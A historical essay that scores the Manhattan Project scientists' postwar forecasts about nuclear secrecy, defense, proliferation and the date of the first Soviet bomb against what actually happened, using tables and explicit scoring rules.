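# The atomic scientists' forecasts about the arms race and nuclear war, and how they turned out

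## The atomic scientists, what they predicted, and how a prediction can be scored

The atomic scientists were the Manhattan Project scientists, and some close colleagues, who spoke publicly about nuclear weapons after 1945. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. They warned that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no defense would stop it, that an arms race would begin, and that war would probably follow unless the world put atomic energy under common control. They gave most of these warnings during the atomic monopoly, the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

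### How they organized

People at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, talked little about the future until Japan surrendered. William Higinbotham, a physicist who had built timing circuits for the first test, described this period in letters and memoirs that his daughter compiled (Higinbotham and Schletter, in *Who was Willy Higinbotham?*). The public reaction to Hiroshima discouraged him and his friends. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, said the Soviets would need fifteen years to build a bomb, and congressmen talked about defenses. About sixty people met on 20 August 1945. Ten days later, about five hundred founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, with Higinbotham as its first chairman.

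They settled on a three-part message: there is no secret, there is no defense, and there must be world control. The physicist Edward Teller refused to accept the third part because it was a political conclusion, not a technical one. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, answered in a remark that reached Los Alamos later that anyone who shouts "fire" in a packed theater ought to point out the exits as well. That is a fair point about how to warn people, but it doesn't answer Teller's objection. Physicists know more than senators about uranium, but it is much less clear that they know more about what governments will do.

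The Chicago scientists founded their own group on 26 September 1945. According to the American Institute of Physics catalog entry *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*, any past or present scientific employee of the Manhattan Project could join. In December the group began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Nuclear Museum reports that Eugene Rabinowitch, one of its founders, edited the *Bulletin* until his death in 1973.

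The laboratories joined forces in response to the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have set up a commission of military and civilian experts to control atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. By the end of that month, the science writer Daniel Garisto reports, scientists at the four main project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to lobby senators. This effort led to the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Higinbotham soon wanted to admit every scientist, partly because he expected the project's staff to scatter to their old universities. Some members objected that this would dilute the prestige of having worked on the bomb. Higinbotham prevailed, and the group became the Federation of American Scientists.

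The last of these groups was the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Szilard and Albert Einstein, who had not worked on the bomb, set up in May 1946, mainly to raise money. That November the committee opened a campaign to raise $1,000,000 to tell the public six "statements of fact", which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed in full.

### The two main texts and the claims in them

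The first full statement of the forecasts was *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret report for the War Department finished on 11 June 1945, before the first atomic explosion. Rabinowitch drafted it for a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck. People remember the report because it advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, but it also made most of the predictions that scientists would soon be making in public. Army censors inked out parts of every copy, and one changed the committee's description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than the rocket bomb to a thousand times.

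The main public text is *One World or None* (Arnold, Bohr and colleagues, 1946), a one-dollar paperback that the Federation brought out in March 1946 and that sold about 100,000 copies. TIME's *World War III Preview*, a notice from the week the book appeared, recommended it to "Americans who would like to die a natural death". The book includes essays by Einstein, Szilard and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. It also includes essays by the air force general H. H. Arnold and the columnist Walter Lippmann. Each author was responsible only for their own essay, so a prediction in the book may not be an atomic scientist's.

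Four claims recur, though the wording shifts from one group to the next.

| Claim | Franck and colleagues, June 1945, secret | Los Alamos group, 1945, from Higinbotham and Schletter | Emergency Committee, November 1946, from Princeton Alumni Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret | Secrecy will protect the United States for a few years at most. Others may need 3 or 4 years to overcome its head start, and 8 or 10 to draw even | Scientists anywhere can work it out. Another country will have a bomb within a few years | Other nations can rediscover the processes by themselves |
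| No defense | Science cannot promise efficient protection. Dispersing cities and industry would reduce the danger | Nobody can intercept every bomb, so a country cannot gamble on defenses alone | There is no military defense, and people should expect none. Preparedness is futile |
| Arms race | Certain to follow the first revelation of the bomb, unless there is effective international control | Far more effective bombs will come, in large numbers | Bombs are already cheap to make in large numbers, and will become more destructive |
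| War | The race is "likely" to lead to one | A war would annihilate the important cities of every country in it | If war breaks out, atomic bombs will "surely destroy our civilization" |

The Franck committee gave officials forecasts with dates and hedges, but the forecasts the Emergency Committee gave the public seventeen months later had neither. In a fundraising letter in January 1947, Einstein (1947) reduced the first two claims to "there is no secret and there is no defense". This may be just the usual effect of shortening an argument for a leaflet, and scientists did still give dates in *One World or None*. But the loss of detail makes the most widely circulated versions the hardest to score. The Emergency Committee was more cautious about war in one respect. Franck's committee had called war likely, while the Emergency Committee described what a war would do without predicting one.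 But it added that the only solution was international control and, eventually, the abolition of war.

### The plan for international control, and its failure

Many of the atomic scientists' forecasts were conditional. They predicted what would happen unless governments agreed to international control, which meant placing uranium, reactors and bomb-making under a world authority with powers of inspection. Events can test such a forecast only if governments don't establish that control.

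On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada came close to accepting the scientists' diagnosis, declaring that there could be no adequate military defense against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. The public was less persuaded. In polls that September, about 70 percent of Americans and over 90 percent of the congressmen asked objected to sharing atomic secrets with other countries, according to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*.

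Five consultants to the State Department had a plan ready by March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants, and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above them. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee the plants that could make bomb material, and license peaceful uses. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that the authority would own the mines because nobody could make a bomb without raw uranium, however much they knew. The authority would also have to work at the forefront of the technology, because people who only inspected would not know enough to recognize a threat.

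President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents, to present the plan. Baruch added fixed penalties for violators, which no country could veto in the United Nations Security Council. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only once the system was in place. He presented the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the weapons first and add measures to enforce the ban afterwards. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December. By early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan had no prospect of being adopted.

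Accounts differ on whether international control ever had a chance. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version of the plan but rejected Baruch's immediately. The Department of Energy's historians see no sign that the Soviets ever meant to negotiate, and cite a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Whoever was to blame, we can check the scientists' forecasts of what would happen without international control, because there was none. We can't test their other claim, that control would have prevented the race. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, falls well short of what they asked for, because it regulates and inspects but doesn't own the world's uranium.

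### Rules for scoring

Historians and forecasting researchers have repeatedly found it hard to tell what old predictions were predictions of. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, calls this the problem of specification. Specifying a forecast means stating which event it is about and the date from which its years are counted. "Five years until the Russians have the bomb" could mean five years until they understood the physics, had a working reactor, tested a device, held a stockpile, or could deliver a bomb to an American city. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the starting date shifted too.

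The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, thinks that vagueness often helps pundits survive professionally. If they predict something vivid and alarming but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, they can never be proved wrong. The atomic scientists were usually more specific, but not always, and five questions help to sort their forecasts.

1. What event did the forecaster predict? Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for a grant-making foundation, points out that even a loosely worded forecast can be judged if every reasonable reading of it came true, or if none did.
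2. By when, counting from what date?
3. On what condition, and did the condition hold?
4. In public or in private? Someone who warns the public is usually also trying to change what happens, and may sharpen the message to do it. A secret forecast like the Franck committee's shows what people told officials when no audience was listening, and it could do nothing for their public reputation at the time.
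5. Compared with whom? Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build up a fine record by making easy predictions. The natural comparison is with the generals, intelligence analysts and strategists who were forecasting the same things, and with the lazy guess that a great power will copy any weapon it has seen work.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A forecast is right if its condition held and the event happened as described, within the time given. It is partly right if only some of its parts came true, or if the event happened at the wrong time. It is wrong if the condition held and the time ran out without anything of the kind happening. It is not testable if the condition never held, if there was no time limit and the event could still happen, or if the wording would fit almost any outcome. The verdict covers only the event, and the reasoning has to be judged separately because a forecaster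 can reach the right answer by a bad argument.

An invented example shows why a prediction can be hard to score. In 1950 an engineer tells a coastal town, "Unless you rebuild the sea wall, there will be a disastrous flood." The town rebuilds half the wall, and in 1961 a storm puts ankle-deep water into two streets. The engineer's friends say that the flood came as predicted and would have been far worse if the town had rebuilt nothing. The engineer's critics say that two wet streets are not a disaster. They can't settle the dispute, because the engineer never said how much of the wall had to be rebuilt, how much water would count as a disaster, or how soon the flood would come.

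Now suppose the engineer had said, "If the wall is still under four meters at the end of 1952, there is a 70 percent chance that water will stand a meter deep in the market square before 1963." If the town builds the full wall, the forecast can't be tested. If it doesn't, and the square floods, the forecast is right. If the square stays dry, that counts only slightly against the engineer, since a 70 percent forecast should fail three times in ten. The Franck committee's forecast has the same problem, and it gives only the word "likely" instead of a number. A single outcome, whether or not it includes a nuclear war, can't show whether "likely" was the right word.

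A forecasting record also depends on which forecasts people choose to score. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while people who don't believe in it list the embarrassing ones. Even if both lists are accurate, they are weak evidence of how often forecasters are right. A single anecdote can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, is often cited as a failed forecaster because he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". *Failures in technology forecasting*, an online essay, argues that he may have been well calibrated if he meant a chance of about 10 percent. A commenter replied that the essay had found no factual error in the story and no evidence for a different reading of it.

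Admirers of the atomic scientists have selected which of their predictions to highlight. *Revisiting One World or None*, Ivan Oelrich's 2007 introduction to *One World or None* for the Federation of American Scientists, is more candid than most tributes. It calls the essays "remarkably prescient in many ways", but rates the political predictions as mixed and concedes that none of the contributors foresaw the Cold War's division into two blocs. Still, the Federation was marking the work of its own founders. Hindsight adds to the problem, because people tend to believe afterwards that they had guessed correctly all along. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that badly specified judgments in published work are easy to defend after the fact. That paper is about historians' guesses at what closed archives contain, but its warning also applies to the scientists'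 forecasts.

There are small errors too. The publisher of a recent reissue credits the phrase "There Is No Defense" to the chemist Harold Urey, but the book's table of contents lists it as the title of an essay by the physicist Louis Ridenour. The Franck Report circulates in two versions. The summary of the original predicts that within ten years a bomb could destroy more than five square miles of a city; in the edited text of *The "Franck Report"* the figure is ten. The edited text also lacks a sentence in which the committee doubted that the first bombs would be enough to break Japan's will or ability to resist. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, so that guess doesn't look good, though historians still argue about how much the bombs had to do with the surrender.

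## The claim that the bomb held no lasting secret

The rest of the atomic scientists' message depended on the claim that there was no secret. If the United States could keep the bomb to itself, Americans would have little reason to worry about defenses, and even less to hand their uranium mines to a world authority. The slogan combined two claims, that other countries could build a bomb without American help and that they would. The first claim concerns physics and industrial capacity. Most people who made numerical forecasts about the second were badly wrong.

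### The argument in the Franck Report

Franck and colleagues wrote that the fundamental facts of nuclear power were common knowledge. The British knew as much as the Americans about the wartime science, though not about every engineering process, and French physicists had helped to create the field before the war. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts and their implications by 1940, and had enough experience to retrace the American steps "within a few years", however hard the United States tried to conceal them. Friendly countries held the largest known uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore, and it covered a fifth of the earth's land. Franck and colleagues thought the chance that so large a country had no large reserves was too small to rely on for American security.

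The scientists said little about how the Soviets would build the factories needed for a bomb. They expected American industrial strength to give the United States more and better bombs, but they never argued that other countries might lack the industry to build any.

Later evidence supports them on the physics. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how quickly the idea of a chain reaction spread after news of fission came out in January 1939. Fermi, Oppenheimer and, in Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie each thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard begged them to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April. Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, studied Soviet journals in the Library of Congress and concluded that Soviet nuclear physics in 1940 was as advanced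 as any country's. Two young Soviet physicists had been the first to show that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Time reported that Ruggles and Kramish thought people should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb took so long.

But knowing the basic facts was far from knowing how to make a bomb. All five major powers tried during the war, and only the American project succeeded. Small mistakes delayed the Soviet and German projects by years. Ord explains that Soviet physicists wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and the material that slows neutrons down. Spacing lumps of uranium through the material works much better. German scientists, in the country where fission was discovered, gave up on using graphite to slow neutrons after mismeasuring its properties, and didn't try the better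 arrangement until February 1945.

### Groves and the manufacturers

General Groves thought the real obstacle was industry, and he had consulted companies that worked on the bomb, as Houghton (2014) describes in *(W)Archives*. On 21 May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read said the workers there had let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June several company heads spoke to the Interim Committee, the officials and scientists planning postwar nuclear policy. DuPont's president said the company had needed between 10,000 and 15,000 other companies to finish Hanford on time. The president of Tennessee Eastman doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for an electromagnetic plant like his. Union Carbide's vice president pointed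 to the more than five million delicate barriers that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that even if the United States had sent the Soviets "complete blueprints" on the day of victory over Japan, they could not have built a bomb in less than a decade. The drawings for Oak Ridge alone would weigh more than 230 tons.

Groves ran the project's security, so it was odd for him to argue that 230 tons of blueprints wouldn't help the Soviets much. If that were true, there was little point in locking them up. Taken strictly, his argument put him in agreement with the scientists that secrecy wasn't what protected the United States, though he thought something else did.

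The Soviet test came fourteen months later. Houghton attributes the misjudgment to mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way. They didn't have to, because the Manhattan Project had pursued several methods at once to meet a wartime deadline. Ord estimates that Oak Ridge accounted for 60 percent of the cost and Hanford for only 20 percent. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so its builders needed something like Hanford and did not require most of what was in Groves's 230 tons of drawings. A uranium plant didn't have to match American standards either. Time noted after the Soviet test that uranium-235 from inferior equipment explodes just as well.

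### What the United States gave away

In August 1945 President Truman promised that the three countries with the secret of the bomb would keep that secret until there was a way to control the bomb, according to The Nation's *Atom Bomb*. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, his government published an official account of how the United States had built it.

Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the account, which became known as the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned it because he expected the project's scientists to scatter after the war and talk. Once the account was published, scientists were free to discuss what was in it, but he could have them prosecuted for revealing the key details he had kept out. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, calls this a delicate game between openness and secrecy. Smyth later recalled that his intended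 title, "Atomic Bombs", was missing from the first printed version for reasons of secrecy.

The book named the secret sites and explained fission and the chain reaction, as the Nuclear Museum notes. It also covered uranium separation, reactor construction and plutonium production. It left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

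Ord thinks the book would have greatly helped most countries but did little for the Soviets, who already had much of it from spies and used it mainly to check the spies' reports. The one exception concerned "poisoning", in which the by-products of fission threaten to shut a reactor down. The first version mentioned it, but the Americans deleted the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion, and realized that poisoning mattered.

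The explosions revealed more than the book did. Before July 1945 nobody knew for certain that a bomb would work, or whether building one would take years or decades. Ord compares a government in that position to a bidder who holds back in an auction where everyone pays and only the winner gets anything. After Hiroshima every government knew that the money would buy a weapon, and the Soviets expanded their program at once.

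The Franck Report argued against using the bomb early, partly because if the United States held off, other countries would have to enter the race on guesswork, without knowing that the "thing does work". The most careful version of the no-secret argument therefore treated the fact that the bomb worked as a secret that might be worth keeping for a while. The report also admitted that other governments might already know enough to make the delay pointless, and the Soviet government did know enough.

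### What the spies took

Spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British study of whether a bomb was feasible. The Soviets had it about as soon as American scientists did. In March 1943 they learned that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over a very detailed description of the implosion bomb.

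Ord reports that people often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom he cites, says two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report. On that reckoning, the most valuable information the spies stole became public 29 months later. Two years may be too high, since the Soviet program stayed at laboratory scale until the end of the war and couldn't do much with the early information. Nobody can check these estimates, because they depend on how long the Soviets would have taken without spies.

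Anyone who said "there is no secret" in 1945, and meant literally that other countries already knew everything important, was mistaken. Soviet physicists had missed plutonium and got reactors wrong, and they needed papers stolen by spies to correct these errors.

The Franck committee claimed only that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, which is the fairer claim to judge. Soviet spying supports it, because theft is one way secrets end. Even if the Soviet Union had needed two more years without spies, it would have had a bomb in 1951, still within "a few years" of the war. The Emergency Committee went further and told the public that other nations could rediscover the processes by themselves. The first two countries to follow the United States didn't test that claim, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and Britain had scientists there. A better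 test came in the 1960s.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from published sources alone. Officials at the time called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem", where N was the number of countries that might end up with them. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment.

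The bomb had to have a "militarily significant" yield, enough for a few such bombs to change a small country's standing with its neighbors. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The team could use Livermore's computers but had to deal with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's reactions could give anything away. They could have designed a Hiroshima-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, much sooner, but they chose plutonium implosion, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The work took about three person-years, and the design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. After their last briefing at Livermore, a weapons designer named James Frank told them that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

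The design from the Nth Country Experiment is hard to judge because censors removed nearly all the relevant evidence, as Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. In the surviving fragments, two Livermore reviewers report that their own calculations differed from the designers' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, and concluded that there was no evidence of success.

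Documents released since then weaken that conclusion. A State Department notice from the time announced that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design", and Frank told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. These are officials' summaries, but the bomb would probably have exploded. Outsiders can't tell how powerfully because the yield is still classified.

The experiment is better evidence about the 1960s than about 1945, because the designers knew a bomb could work and had two decades of new literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Frank also doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* goes too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon.

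The Livermore report also supports part of what Groves had said. A country with a design still needs plutonium, which is the expensive part. One appendix estimates that producing enough for a small arsenal would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. That is a lot for a poor country, but far less than the $1.8 billion spent on the Manhattan Project. The Franck committee had suggested rationing uranium ore as perhaps the simplest form of international control, and *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman 2005) credits the committee with seeing that getting the material was the main obstacle to building a bomb.

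### How many countries would build one

In *One World or None*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the bomb, wrote that "any one of several determined foreign nations" could duplicate the American work in about five years. Their estimate applied only to countries determined to build a bomb. The Soviet Union was, and so was Britain, which tested its first bomb in 1952. Canada had worked on the wartime project and finished the war with a small reactor of its own, but it never seriously considered building a bomb.

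Later forecasters tended to forget about determination. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, said in 1960 that no country had resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was able to. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, points out that Canada already had. The National Planning Association, an American research group, listed 26 countries in 1960 that had or might soon have the means. Only four of them went on to build bombs: France, China, India and, for a while, South Africa. The list left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all did. (Dobson and Selden later used the association's report as one of their sources on bomb design.)

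Mueller collects several forecasts with dates attached.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Nuclear-armed states by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1958 | Might well be 16 by 1968 | Five, or six with Israel | Wrong |
| C. P. Snow, British novelist and former physicist, about 1960 | China and "several other states" within six years | China only | Partly right |
| John F. Kennedy, 1960 campaign | Perhaps "ten, fifteen, twenty" with a nuclear capacity by 1964 | Five | Wrong, if "capacity" meant weapons |
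| President Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, "unless we are successful" | Six in 1970, seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts | Not testable |

Whether Kennedy's 1960 forecast was right depends on what he meant by "nuclear capacity". If he meant the ability to build a bomb, he may have been about right, since the Planning Association thought that twelve countries could soon start a successful program. If he meant having bombs, he was wrong by a factor of two to four. By 1963 he was talking about countries that "may have these weapons", so he seems to have moved to the second meaning. By then he had also added a condition, and his supporters can say that it never held, because governments went on to agree on a partial test ban and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

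A simple guess would have been more accurate than any of these forecasts. Someone who assumed in 1945 that the great powers would copy a weapon they had seen work, and who counted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as the great powers, would have named exactly the five countries that had tested a bomb by the end of 1964. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: those five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Mueller reports that nearly fifty countries were capable of building a bomb by 2000.

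### Why most capable countries abstained

Mueller, a political scientist, thinks most governments decided nuclear weapons weren't worth having, because they are expensive, take a country's best scientists away from other work and alarm the neighbors. Argentina's leaders had hoped for status from nuclear technology, but came to fear a costly arms race with Brazil. Canada is his best case. In 1945 it resembled Britain in most of the ways that ought to matter. It had the skills and resources, no obvious enemy and no nuclear-armed protector. But unlike Britain, it didn't think of itself as a great power. Mueller also draws on the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who finds that few leaders really want the bomb, and that those who do act more from fear and pride than from calculation.

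The rival explanation is that treaties and alliances held countries back. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The American ambassador George Bunn estimated in 2002 that without the treaty 30 to 40 countries would have the bomb, including Australia, Italy and Sweden. An allied government that expects the United States to retaliate on its behalf has less need for a bomb, and may lose that protection if it builds one. In the late 1970s the United States pressed Taiwan hard to drop any work that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union had no need to persuade its satellites, several of which were on the Defense Department's 1963 list of twenty potential nuclear powers.

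Mueller disputes the case for the treaty by citing the political scientist Richard Betts, who asked for an example of a country that would have sought or tested nuclear weapons but held back because of the treaty. Betts could think of none. Japan decided against the bomb before it ratified the treaty, while Iraq and Libya signed it and ran secret programs anyway. The challenge is a little unfair. If a treaty reassures a country that its neighbors aren't building bombs, that country may never start a program, and there will be no evidence that the treaty stopped it.

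The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, so it can't explain why the forecasts for 1964 and 1968 failed. Alliances were in place by then, but Britain and France both belonged to NATO when they tested their first bombs, and Canada had passed up the chance to build one before NATO existed. Mueller is probably right that most of the countries on these lists never much wanted the bomb. Alliances and American pressure probably mattered more for the few that had serious reasons to want one, such as Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany.

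The scientists were right that other countries could build the bomb. The Soviet Union built one four years after Hiroshima and Britain did so after seven, and dozens of countries have since become able to build one. The scientists' public argument was weaker than their conclusion, because it left out espionage and the factories needed to make a bomb.

The claim that other countries would build the bomb was partly right. The Franck committee said that other countries "may" have bombs within ten years, and two did. The forecasts that went badly wrong, of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers, came about fifteen years later, mainly from politicians, intelligence analysts and planners. But the claim that there was no secret gave the public no reason to expect that a country able to build the bomb, like Canada, would not want it.

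## When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

In 1945 the Soviet Union was the only rival with both the motive and the resources to build a bomb soon, so the length of the American atomic monopoly depended on Soviet factories and physicists. Beliefs about how long it would last affected how quickly Americans wanted to demobilize the army and how hard they wanted to press for international control. Guesses about when the Soviet Union would have the bomb ranged from two years to never. They can be checked against the date of the first Soviet test, 29 August 1949.

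### The dated forecasts

The earliest forecast in the table below dates from autumn 1944, when Vannevar Bush, who directed American research for the war, and his colleague James Conant wrote an analysis for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They wrote that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, and proposed an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and factory in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to President Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

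Gordin collected most of the other forecasts. The CIA's come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study by a member of the agency's history staff. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) quotes a book by Harrison Brown, a chemist who had worked on plutonium for the bomb, which warned that the monopoly might last only three more years. Time's *Heads Up* printed a statement by American scientists in autumn 1945. Irving Langmuir, a General Electric chemist who had visited the Soviet Union that summer, gave his estimate to a Senate committee, and the Wanganui Chronicle reported it in *Atomic Race* (1945).

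Where a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the midpoint, so that nobody gains by being vague. A forecast counts as right if it falls within about a year of the Soviet test, partly right if within about two, and wrong otherwise. These limits are arbitrary, but nearly everyone forecast in whole years.

| Forecaster | Date made | Public or secret | Predicted date | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
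| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | Secret | Autumn 1947 to autumn 1948 (3 or 4 years) | About 17 months too early | Partly right |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Secret | Summer 1948 to summer 1949 (3 or 4 years from the first demonstration) | 7 months too early | Right |
| American scientists' statement | Autumn 1945 | Public | Autumn 1947 to autumn 1950 (2 to 5 years) | About 5 months too early | Right |
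| Groves, at the War Department | 28 September 1945 | Secret | 1950 or 1953 with a major effort (5 or 8 years) | 1 or 4 years too late | Right or wrong, depending on the reading |
| Groves, to the House | 9 October 1945 | Public | 1950 to 1965 (5 to 20 years) | 8½ years too late | Wrong |
| Szilard, to the House | 18 October 1945 | Public | October 1951 (6 years) | 2 years too late | Partly right |
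| Groves, to the Senate | 29 November 1945 | Public | 1960 to 1965, more likely 1965 (15 to 20 years) | 16 years too late | Wrong |
| Langmuir, to the Senate | About 1 December 1945 | Public | Late 1948 (about 3 years) | 9 months too early | Right |
| Harrison Brown | Early 1946 | Public | Early 1949 (3 years) | About 6 months too early | Right |
| Seitz and Bethe | March 1946 | Public | August 1950 or March 1951 (about 5 years) | 11 or 18 months too late | Right or partly right |
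| CIA | 31 October 1946 | Secret | 1950 to 1953 | 2 years 4 months too late | Wrong for a first test |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Private letter | Not "for a long time to come" | The test came 16 months later | Wrong |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | Public | 1952 at the earliest (at least 4 years) | At least 2 years 8 months too late | Wrong |
| CIA | July 1948 | Secret | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months too late | Wrong |
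| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | Public | Late 1952 (about 4 years) | 3 years too late | Wrong |

Groves gave three different estimates in nine weeks. At a closed meeting in September, he allowed the Soviets three years for the science and five years "by major effort" for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. The notes of the meeting don't make clear whether the three years and the five were concurrent or consecutive. In October he told the House it would take five to twenty years, depending on how "all-out" the Soviets went and how little they cared about security. In November he told the Senate it would take fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. TIME reported that he told senators twenty to sixty years.

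These answers don't contradict one another, because Groves attached a different condition to each. The Soviets did make an all-out effort, and his October minimum of five years for that case was only a year too long. But he emphasized the larger numbers to his audiences, and he seems to have believed them. He had already been saying twenty years in the spring.

Other officials gave a range instead of a date. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, estimated that the Soviet Union would need "a minimum of say four years or a maximum of twenty". The first Soviet test came thirteen days before his minimum. Patterson, his successor, gave the same range in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, and attributed it to the scientists, industrialists and army officers closest to the project. The range was probably that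 wide because it included all of their estimates. Stimson argued that the date mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be willing partners by the time they had the bomb.

### Two forecasts scored in full

Seitz and Bethe reached their estimate of about five years for a determined country by comparing Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland on their motives, scientific talent, technology, starting points and access to uranium. After the Soviet test, Time's *Striking Twelve* counted from Hiroshima and called some of the early guesses, including theirs, "remarkably accurate". On that count the five years ended on 6 August 1950, and the Soviets were eleven months early. Gordin counts from 1946, when the essay appeared, and gets 1951. The forecast therefore missed by one or two calendar years, or by eighteen months if counted from March 1946. Whether it was right or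 only partly right depends on the starting date.

Seitz and Bethe called their essay "How Close Is the Danger?", so a reader in 1946 would surely have understood them to mean five years from then. On that reading they were partly right about the Soviet Union. Taken literally, their five years began when a determined nation set out to build a bomb. The Soviets began working on the physics in the middle of the war, about six years before their test, so by that measure the estimate was about a year too short. Neither Sweden nor Switzerland ever built a bomb, so nobody can say how long either would have needed.

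The CIA's forecast is easier to judge. By 1 July 1948 its analysts were giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. That September they stated that both dates referred to the explosion of a first bomb, and they repeated the forecast in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The test came fourteen months after the July 1948 estimate, not sixty, so they had overestimated the remaining time by a factor of more than four. Their earliest possible date was also ten months late, which is a worse mistake, because an earliest possible date should hold even if everything goes well for the other side.

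In its first estimate, of October 1946, the agency had expected the Soviets to bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. If that meant producing bombs in some number, the estimate may have been right, since the Soviets didn't test a second bomb until September 1951. Steury observes that the analysts' forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they did more work.

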